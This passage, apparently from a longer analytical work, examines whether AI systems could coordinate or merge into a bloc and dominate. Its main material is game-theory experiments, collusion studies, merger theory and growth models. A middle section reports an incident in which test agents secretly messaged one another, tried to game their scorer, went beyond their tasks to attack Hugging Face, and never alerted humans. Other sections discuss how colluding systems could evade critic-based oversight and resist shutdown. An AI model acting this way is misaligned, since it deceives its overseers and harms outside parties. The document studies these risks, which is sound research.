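In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a public goods game to test whether models treat their copies differently from strangers. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player who contributed one point got back 0.8 and so lost 0.2, while the pair together gained 0.6. A player who valued its partner's points as much as its own would contribute everything, and one who cared only about its own score would contribute nothing.

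The main experiments paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. Some models were told that they were playing against another AI agent, and others were told, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. Models instructed to serve the common good generally gave less when they thought they were playing against themselves, and models instructed to be selfish gave more. Llama 4 was an exception. The differences reached 4 points a round, but they shrank when the experimenters reworded the instructions and stopped repeating who the opponent was.

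In a further experiment, four real copies of each model played together. When told to serve the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it was also told that the other players were copies of itself. When told to be selfish, Qwen3 also contributed more to its copies, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. These were toy games between models that are now old, but the results count against the idea that models are generally loyal to copies of themselves.

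Two selfish copies can still have a reason to cooperate, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more. But suppose a player believes there is a chance *p* that the other will make the same choice it does, and that otherwise the other will do the opposite. On average, it expects

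3p

points from cooperating, and

p + 5(1 − p)

from defecting. Cooperation is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the other player always defects when it doesn't make the same choice, cooperation is better whenever *p* is above 1/3.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since choosing to cooperate does not cause the other player to cooperate. The reasoning holds under evidential decision theory, where a player's choice counts as evidence of what a similar player will do, but not under causal decision theory, where only the effects of a choice count. The disagreement matters in practice for exact copies, since the same program may be making both choices.

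In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0 to 100% for how similar the other player was to them. When the instructions did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached 60 to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. Each figure comes from only ten samples, but Claude Haiku 4.5's drop from 70% to zero is unlikely to be chance.

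The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated for selfish reasons. All of them weighed their own payoff, and as the score rose, more of them argued that similar players would make the same choice. They rarely mentioned the total benefit to both players. They were coordinating without a shared aim, so the coordination could end as soon as a copy saw a way to gain by acting differently.

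Similarity also becomes less useful in larger groups. In their mathematical model, Kundu and colleagues assume that if one of *n* players switches strategy, each of the others will do the same with probability *b*. They prove that in a stable outcome of a symmetric game, no player does worse than under the best shared strategy by more than

R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

where R is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With *b* = 0.95, the possible shortfall is 5% of that difference for two players but more than 99% for 100 players. This is a worst case, and some games avoid it. But the experiments also found that cooperation became very difficult with more than two players.

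The models were also easy to influence. Some cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. Kundu and colleagues mention an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether it was the same model. A copy's beliefs about its partner may therefore matter more than whether they really are copies. Kundu and colleagues also count agents as exact copies only if they have the same instructions, which two agents with different tasks would not have.

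Two larger comparisons give more reason to expect copies to work together. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten games and found that most cooperated with copies of themselves at least as much as with other models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often coordinated without communicating, by choosing whatever option stood out. They frequently did as well as people or better, although they failed when the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or cultural knowledge. Different models could also coordinate this way, so the result is a reason to expect good coordination among AI systems generally.

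### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents organised themselves on a large scale without any person asking them to. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give a detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

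Like the two programmers, most of the agents had different tasks, but many had the same problem. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject obvious cheating, so information about the scorer was useful to all of them, and they hoped to find some at Hugging Face.

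The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or making the group stronger. The classification was rough and the categories overlapped, but it suggests that nearly all of them expected to benefit from the attack themselves.

### How the agents divided the work

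One agent did much of the organising before the attack. The agent that had set up the main message board gave it a file of notes and let it take over, because it had the same task and a much larger budget. It then sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their work on to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. Other agents coordinated the attack itself and assigned participants to separate areas of work, which they called "lanes".

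The agents developed procedures as they went along. An agent could put a "hold" on shared files, name an "owner" for a job or "veto" a proposal. At least two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Nobody wrote to the first mailbox, but other agents adopted the second agent's idea. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures. These procedures fit the prediction in *AGIs as collectives* that a group of AI systems could redesign its own rules.

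The procedures did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had changed shared files despite its hold. The main coordinator complained that too many agents were duplicating one another's work. Early on 12 July, many runs ended at once, probably because of an outside process, and the group lost every central attack coordinator that the investigators had identified. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had not produced what the agents wanted.

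Still, Wijk and colleagues believe the group did several things that a single agent of similar ability could not have done, even with much more time. In some of the group's experiments, an agent had to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result.

### Agents that gave up their runs, and agents that refused

Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers for these experiments, usually agents with little budget left. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent's task was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds", and the agent apparently went ahead. Another agent worried about wasting the very large budget it had left. Others urged it to make the sacrifice, and it agreed after reasoning that its chance of success was probably close to zero anyway.

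These agents behaved somewhat like members of a superorganism, but they sacrificed little. Unlike Shulman's soldiers, who would give up their lives, these agents mostly gave up tasks they thought they had already failed, because many believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. A stronger test would be whether an agent gave up a task it expected to complete. One agent faced something close to this choice. It had first suggested a way to learn about the scorer, and had prepared an ambitious version of the experiment for the end of its own run. It then decided that the risk to its task was too high and the benefit to others too small, and deleted what it had prepared.

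Some agents refused on ethical grounds. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person to ask for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in, although many had noted that it was outside their task or questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. The agents' shared dispositions therefore seem to have led a large majority of them, but not all, to support the attack.

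### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the main model involved or search the company's systems themselves, so they relied on data from OpenAI, including about 1,300 transcripts that they believe cover slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or anything that happened after 13 July.

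The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied, and they warn that the summaries may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

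OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that they made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

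Critics have asked why OpenAI ran such tests on machines with any connection to one another or to the internet. The investigators do not answer this, because they had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. Some critics also object to calling the agents "rogue", because the agents were trying very hard to pass their test. If that is right, the agents faced the same problem and tended to help one another, which is much less than having a shared plan for the world.

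### Whether being copies made the difference

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents were therefore copies in the ordinary sense, though they had different tasks and different records of what had happened to them. Their similarity may have helped them. Newcomers understood the board quickly, and agents with the same task called one another "exact duplicates" and formed teams.

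But nobody has run the same test with a mixture of unrelated models, so we can't tell how much the agents cooperated because they were copies. Their training may also explain it. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and agents with that habit might cooperate with anyone who sent them a sensible request. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also used the board and joined the attack, so an agent did not have to be a copy of the main model to take part.

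## Whether different AI systems could combine into one bloc

The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated easily, partly because nearly all of them were seeking the same information. AI systems from different developers may have less in common. One might serve a government, while another might have acquired an unintended goal in training. To act as one bloc, they would have to agree on a compromise, and each would need some assurance that the others would keep to it.

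### Merging instead of trading

Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) begins with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and staff may not want what the owners want.

Two AI systems would face the same choice, and Dai thought merging might suit them much better. They could build a third system to pursue a weighted average of their aims, then transfer all their information and property to it. The new system would have no staff with aims of their own. Each original system would have to check the new one only once, while it was being built. Dai thought this would be much easier than finding out what code an existing system is really running. He concluded that any society of AI systems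 might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

The founders could design the successor so that neither would lose anything by transferring its resources first. If only one had done so, the successor would act exactly as that founder would have acted alone. It would carry out the compromise only once both had transferred their resources. This would remove the temptation for one founder to keep its resources and attack after the other had handed over everything.

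### What the successor would aim at

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 about the form such a compromise must take. Suppose each member of a group has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and always chooses the option with the highest expected number. Suppose the group as a whole should choose in the same way. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and prefers an option that some members like better and none likes worse. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' functions, which for two members is

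U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

If the successor gives the first founder's values a weight of 0.6 and the second's a weight of 0.4, an option worth 10 to the first and nothing to the second scores 6. An option worth nothing to the first and 20 to the second scores 8, so the successor would choose it. Over many decisions, each founder mostly gets what it wants on the issues it cares about most. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the founders would have to bargain over them.

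In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Wei Dai (2008) found cases where AI systems would not agree to merge into one that maximizes a weighted sum of their goals. In one, an AI system succeeds only if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another succeeds only if at least 60% becomes staples. Suppose a merged system would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, and a 90% chance of reaching the staple goal. With equal weights, it would make only paperclips. The staple system could foresee this and would refuse to merge, even though both might lose everything in a war.

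A coin toss would give each founding AI system an almost even chance of having its goal pursued. But a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their goals has no reason to toss a coin, because gambling between two goals can never score higher than pursuing the better one. The founders could toss the coin themselves and build a successor with only the winner's goal, but the loser would have to hand over its resources after losing.

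In Dai's other case, two AI systems with different beliefs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which would be worth 2 to them if spent elsewhere. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its guess, which is more than 2. A merged system that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe alone. Both would therefore refuse to merge. Harsanyi's theorem does not help here, because it assumes the parties agree on the probabilities.

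### Programs that can read each other

A compromise also needs enforcement. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though each gets 3 points if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. Neither can punish the other later. People can promise to cooperate, but they can't show each other the thinking that will decide whether they keep the promise.

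The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in 2004 in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. Suppose both submit this program:

*Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise defect.*

Each program finds that the other is identical and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Others had described the same program earlier, the first in 1984, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022).

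This program defects if the other player's code has even one extra space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having identical code and that never cooperate with a program that defects against them. One such program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two programs of this kind cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb turns that fact into an actual proof that they cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that can search only through proofs of limited length.

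AI systems seldom know this much about one another. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, therefore studied programs that have only partial information about their opponents. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible, and simulated evolution also settled at a higher level of cooperation. If the programs learn nothing about each other, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

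Readable code does not guarantee honesty. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which players can read each other's code. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive.

Two very different AI systems could still use the identical-program trick if each put its resources under the control of the same short program, which would be close to merging.

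### A bargain over 100 units

Suppose two AI systems are competing for 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 30 and leave the other 70 to the winner. If both think the first system has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth an average of 0.6 × 70 = 42 units to the first and 0.4 × 70 = 28 to the second. Both would do better under any merger that devotes between 42 and 72 units to the first system's aims and the rest to the second's, such as a split of 60 and 40.

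Now suppose each system puts its own chance of winning at 75%. Each expects 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 units from war. Together they would want at least 105 units, but there are only 100, so no division satisfies both. They would still fight even if they trusted each other completely and could perfectly enforce an agreement.

More generally, let V be the total at stake, D the amount a war would destroy, and p₁ and p₂ each side's estimate of its own chance of winning. A peaceful division can satisfy both sides only if

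(p₁ + p₂)(V − D) ≤ V

With the numbers above, the two systems' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to as much as 100/70, or about 143%, before bargaining fails. Accurate estimates would add up to 100%, so the destruction war would cause leaves room for some overconfidence. If war destroyed only 10 units, the limit would be about 111%. Systems that could fight with less destruction would therefore need to agree more closely about their strength.

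Sharing evidence could bring the systems' estimates closer together, but some evidence loses its value once the other side has seen it. For example, a system that proves it has found a hole in its rival's defences gives the rival a chance to close it.

Language models have been poor at judging their own chances in at least one kind of contest. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), pairs of models argued opposite sides of a question and estimated their own chances of winning. When the opponents were different models, both ended more than 75% confident of winning in 61.7% of debates. The share was 32.5% across all 240 debates, including those between copies of one model, and zero in a version where copies were reminded that their chance was 50%. These are old models, and a debate offers much less hard evidence of strength than a count of robots and chips. But the overconfidence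 was large enough to prevent a deal in the example above.

Both sides also need a binding agreement. Suppose they agree on shares of 60 and 40 but stay separate. The first system might use its larger share to grow faster and demand a new division ten years later. If the second expects this, it may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better. A merger avoids this problem because neither original system remains to renegotiate.

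### Aims that nobody can read

Dai's proposal is easiest to picture for a system whose aims are written as a formula, but a trained network's aims are mixed in with everything else in its parameters. Two systems could exchange their complete files and still be unable to identify each other's aims. It is also far harder to prove how a trained network will behave than to do so for a program a few lines long. Developers already "merge" models in a different sense, by combining their parameters. This is a way to combine skills, and nobody has shown that it produces a fair compromise between two sets of aims.

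The founding AI systems could write the terms in ordinary language instead of a formula, much as a developer writes a model spec. They could then train a successor to follow those terms, and each could run its own tests before transferring anything. But they would face the alignment problem themselves. AI systems capable of competing for control of the world might be much better at solving it than today's developers, so this objection applies most strongly to a merger between systems like today's.

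Another objection is that a system could display a peaceful program while running a different one, or keep a hostile copy on a drive. Merging deals with part of this problem, because the founders would build the successor together, with both watching, and would not need to trust each other's existing code. But a founder with better technical skills might plant a flaw in the successor that the other could not find, or hold back some resources. A hidden copy could do little, though, without hidden chips to run on.

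Shulman suggested how distrustful powers could check on each other without merging. He was writing about emulations, but most of his scheme would work for other software. Each power contributes copies of its emulations to joint inspection teams. The teams run inside a program whose code is open to all and which protects them from tampering. Every member of a team can watch the same sensor feeds and raise the alarm independently. Inspectors may send only short, public messages, so that they can't hide military secrets in them. The powers regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, so they forget what they have seen. A country could therefore admit them without helping its rivals plan an attack. Shulman thought that such arrangements, on a large enough scale, could join many superorganisms into a global singleton.

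Human arms inspectors can't be reset, so software inspectors have a real advantage. But they would still have to find every important site, and each power would have to let them in before it knew what they would discover about its rival. Someone would also have to build the first trusted machine for them to run on.

### Gradual change and human laws

Some sceptics about AI takeover accept that AI systems may one day coordinate far better than people, but expect this ability to grow in small steps. If it does, power should also concentrate gradually, and people could notice the danger and respond before the harm became extreme. These sceptics also expect people to hand control to AI while it coordinates only modestly better than humans do. Smarter successors would then have to deal with the problem of nearly perfect coordination.

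This is a good reason to doubt that today's rival systems will suddenly merge, but a weaker reason to expect people to stop them later. People have known about the harm from climate change for decades and still find it hard to act together. A small improvement in the systems' estimates can also suddenly make agreement possible. In the example of the 100 units, two systems can't agree on any division if each puts its chances at 72%, but they can if each puts them at 71%. Coordination may also go unnoticed, as it did for a while in the Hugging Face incident.

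The same sceptics argue that AI systems will prefer to trade and compromise under the law, because war is wasteful even for the stronger side. Robin Hanson has similarly suggested that people could live comfortably among much more capable robots if the robots kept peace among themselves with the same laws they used with humans. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that systems able to merge would not need laws among themselves. Human property would then lose the protection of a legal system that everyone relies on.

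The post also points out that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change it probably could not merge with one that does not, because the other system would be giving its resources to something a stranger could switch off. A system that accepts human control would therefore be hard to draw into a bloc without its owner's agreement, but it might lose to systems that could join one. If the owner did agree, the merger would be a bargain between the people or governments who control the systems. A president, for example, would have to give up sole command of the machines his power depended on.

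### Keeping systems from colluding

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can use many highly capable AI systems without those systems combining into one bloc. He expects advanced AI to consist largely of separate services with limited tasks. To get good answers, a developer would have several different systems propose them and would reward other systems for finding faults, so any one critic could expose a plot. The systems would also start each problem with no memory of the last and be told only what they needed for the task, which would give them little opportunity to recognise partners or repay favours.

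If ten critics each have an independent 20% chance of reporting a deceptive plan, the probability that none of them reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten always decide alike, that probability rises to 80%. Drexler's argument therefore depends on real diversity among the critics, and critics from several companies could still miss the same problems if they learned from similar data.

Duclaux and colleagues' finding that transparency helps cooperation gives some support to his advice about restricting information. When two AI systems are each tempted to report the other's misconduct, staying silent together is like mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The finding therefore implies that systems that know less about each other should collude less.

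The main difficulty is that customers want agents that remember earlier work, know the background and talk to other agents, and Drexler would restrict these abilities. A careful laboratory might restrict them anyway, but a competitor might not. His precautions also protect people only from systems that people still control. Two misaligned systems that had already escaped their owners could remember and communicate without these restrictions.

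### How different models collude and bargain

The most detailed experiments on collusion concern prices. Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level, and language models can learn to do this without communicating. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a repeated market. Two agents told to value long-term profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one of them pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data about past prices. With five sellers that all valued long-term profit, it was only 3%. Differences in model size had little effect, and a larger and a smaller model together still raised prices 21%, with the larger one leading.

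In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest model from each of four developers. The models set prices for four firms over 200 rounds without communicating, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The models saw past prices and their own profits, and Lee instructed them only to seek long-term profit. On Lee's index, 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits.

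| Models running the four firms | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 |
| GPT only | −0.15 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| All four | 0.02 |

GPT's score was negative because its firms usually set prices so high that customers left, rather than because they competed. On average, mixed markets scored 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment that Lee describes also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Gemini and Claude colluded better together than either did in single-model markets. The market with all four models hardly colluded, but that result was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

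Differences between developers therefore do not reliably prevent collusion. But high prices benefit every seller, so the models did not have to reconcile opposing aims first, as the members of a bloc would.

Bargaining experiments bear more directly on that problem. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max negotiate supply contracts with one another. The buyer knew something about demand that the seller did not. All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement, and each pair of models captured more than 95% of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay. When two models swapped roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points, and Qwen kept only 27% of the gains when it was the seller.

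Private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer's and a seller's price limits are private, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, tested five leading models under such conditions in 15,000 negotiations. The model that won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals opened with extreme demands and then made concessions. The most accommodating model won the smallest share and closed the fewest deals when it was the buyer.

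Models that negotiate well over a price might still refuse to give up their resources permanently, and none of these experiments tested this. A bloc with more than two members would also need a way to make joint decisions. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play three representatives, each seeking the best result for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and any of the three could veto it. In one game, the requested plan would have given the groups 51, 58 and 60 points. The proposer instead offered a plan that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The representative whose group would have received 33 vetoed it, and the groups ended up with 41, 42 and 42.

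In 60 games, the three representatives agreed on a plan that benefited everyone only 6 times, although one of them had asked for such a plan in every game. When the proposer was also shown how many groups would gain from each plan, they agreed on one that benefited everyone 31 times. This was a large improvement, but a proposer choosing at random would have put such a plan to the vote about as often.

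A bloc could avoid vetoes by using majority rule. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, Ali found that 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule and only 2 under unanimity. All 15 majority deals left one group worse off than it would have been with no deal. An AI system that expected to be in the minority would have good reason to stay out of the bloc.

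## Whether rivals with their own AI would still prevent domination

If no bloc forms, an actor seeking domination will face rivals with their own AI. A president whose machines always obey gains little advantage over another president whose machines are equally obedient. Premise 4 of the argument for domination is that, without the human limits, no other barrier would be enough to prevent it. A fair test of this premise is to imagine removing those limits for everyone at once and see what would still prevent domination.

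### Power among competitors with similar means

Sceptics about AI takeover point out that wealth among people, military strength among nations and revenue among companies are all very unequal today, but that a single holder rarely has more than 80% of the total. They argue that if AI systems compete as people, nations and companies do, no single system is likely to end up with nearly everything.

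Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter on how people and AI systems might cooperate, gives one reason power might stay spread out. An AI system that is a small player among many gains from rules that let it use the others' work, so it has reason to help restrain anyone who breaks them. The chapter's model is the US constitution, whose framers set institutions against one another because they did not trust any of them to have the right aims. But this works only while every player stays small, and a bid for domination would change that.

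The historical pattern is also a weaker guide to a world without human limits than it looks, because those limits may have kept power spread out. Firms stop growing partly because their leaders lose control and some staff are disloyal, and quarrels over succession broke up the Mongol empire. Critics also ask why the sceptics leave out the distribution of power among species, since humans now decide the fate of nearly all other large animals. That comparison is imperfect, because humans differ enormously in ability from other animals, whereas the sceptics are discussing rivals with similar abilities.

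The same point applies to Wei Dai's prediction that obedient copies would let one AGI run a whole economy. According to one reply, economies of scale concentrate power only when combined with a gap in capability. If twenty countries have equally good AI and all see that a single system would run each economy best, all can switch and none gains on the others. This is right for countries of equal size, but the United States would gain more from economies of scale than Belgium would. Small countries would therefore have to pool their economies or fall further behind. Several large blocs could still stay level with one another.

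### Trade, conquest and shifts in power

The sceptics argue that war is wasteful even for the stronger side, so an actor able to conquer the world would usually do better to trade. They reason that it might lose a war, and that people who are easy to defeat are hardly a threat. One sceptic who makes these arguments still puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at about 10%.

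Goldstein's philosophy paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines the choice between trade and conquest using the model of war from the example of two AI systems competing for 100 units. In this model, an actor would keep the peace if it already had at least as much as it could expect to end up with by fighting.

However, peace might not protect the weaker side. Suppose the stronger side has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the total and leave the rest to the winner. The stronger side expects 89.1% of the total from war, and the weaker side expects 0.9%. Both would prefer a peaceful deal that left the weaker side with, say, 2%, so the stronger side could get nearly everything without fighting. The destruction war would cause is therefore a good reason to doubt that domination would be violent, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would happen.

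The damage from a war may also look small compared with what the winner would gain. An AI system that could build solar collectors throughout the solar system might treat a ruined Earth as a fifty-year delay. People who could never win a war against it might still build another AI with different aims, which would give the first AI a reason to disarm them.

The sceptics' argument has most trouble when power is shifting quickly. Suppose two sides divide 100 units now and another 100 in a few years. The side that is stronger today has an 80% chance of winning a war now but would have only a 10% chance later. War destroys 10% of everything, and whoever wins a war now gets what is left of both lots. The declining side therefore expects

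0.8 × 0.9 × 200 = 144

from fighting now. If it waits, the rising side will later expect 0.9 × 90 = 81 units from war and will accept no less, which leaves at most 19. Even if the rising side hands over all 100 units today, the declining side gets at most 119, so it prefers to fight. If the odds stayed at 80 to 20, a split of 75 and 25 each time would have satisfied both. The rising side would gladly promise such a split, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it was strong.

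Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such shifts in power between AI systems and humanity. More chips and data make models better, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own improvement. A fast shift is especially dangerous because the declining side has little time to find allies or reach an agreement. One of Goldstein's historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift. Some compromises would themselves shift power. If people and an AI system bargained over whether it could improve itself, or whether they could switch it off, any concession would leave the side that made it weaker in the next round.

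He also expects people and AI systems to disagree about who would win, because there has never been such a war, nobody can turn a test score into a chance of victory, and some leaders may refuse to believe that machines could fight them. Such a war might also be hard to limit. States have sometimes stopped at a coastline or refrained from using gas because each expected the other to do the same, but AI systems might have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return.

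Goldstein restricts his argument to AI with roughly human-level power, because a much stronger system would have almost no need to bargain. His reasoning therefore applies mostly to the period before anyone dominates. It applies to two states with AI as well as to AI and humanity. It makes peaceful trade less certain but doesn't always make domination more likely, since a preventive war might stop the rising side or ruin both.

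### What a lead is worth

Whether a lead produces such a shift depends on how large it is and how long it lasts. Suppose an actor produces 25% of the world's output, a ratio of 1 to 3 with everyone else. To produce 90% it needs a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 27 times higher. If its growth rate stays 30 percentage points a year above the rest of the world's (with continuous compounding), this takes

ln 27 / 0.3 ≈ 11 years

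Rivals are unlikely to stagnate for 11 years. Suppose instead that AI raises the leader's growth rate to *g*, and that the rest of the world hardly grows for *T* years and then reaches the same rate. The ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's then rises by a factor of e^(gT) and levels off. The table shows where a leader that starts with 25% of world output would end up. In the middle column, *g* is 100% a year, so output multiplies by about 2.7 each year.

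| Rivals follow after | Leader's share if output grows 2.7 times a year | Leader's share if output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32% | 84% |
| 7 months | 37% | 98% |
| 14 months | 52% | over 99.9% |

A lead of a few months gives little advantage unless economic growth is extraordinarily fast. Even growth of 2.7 times a year would be far faster than any on record, and most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

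Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, considers a case in which the gap would keep widening. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. The essay uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts at 60 and the rest of the world at 40, they do not trade, and *k* is 0.001. They begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years the bloc produces 600 and the rest of the world 100. The formula would give the bloc infinite output less than two years later, so it must fail before then, but by that time the bloc might already be dominant.

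Under the same formula, a leader that starts with less than half of the world's output is at a disadvantage. The United States produces about a quarter, and if other countries traded freely with one another, they would be the larger bloc and would outgrow it. Forethought suggests two ways the United States could overcome this. First, it and its allies together already produce more than half. Second, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise might take the United States to about 70%.

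No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. Davidson doubts that this would stop a determined leader. If trade broke down and everyone's output fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still produce more than half of the world's output, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. The leader could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

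Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Rivals can copy what the leader has to invent, as China and Japan did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Copying would be hard to prevent after AGI because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn more by selling advice to German manufacturers, for example, but the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks this would most likely be done by an American-led alliance expanding its controls on chip exports to authoritarian states.

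Rivals' ability to prevent domination with their own AI depends partly on the human limits that AI might remove. American companies would spread AI because they compete with one another and the government cannot easily make them stop. A small group that had seized power with obedient AI could block every sale that helped a foreign rival, and rivals would then face a more united opponent than the United States has ever been.

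Some forecasters think rivals would copy the leader's technology too slowly for it to matter. If the leader's AI did research 100 times as fast as people do now, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. By the time human engineers had taken a new robot apart and understood it, the leader would have replaced it with something better. The counter-argument is that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying a machine is easier than inventing it. Which side is right seems to depend largely on how far the followers' AI lags behind the leader's.

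Forethought also notes that members of a winning alliance might hesitate because some of them could later do the same to the rest, a concern Bostrom raised about people who share power. A shared ideology or binding promises might overcome this fear, and if the winner were a single country, its government could prevent a split. The winner might then make its lead permanent in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after its rivals had copied all its technology.

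### How long leads last in 2026

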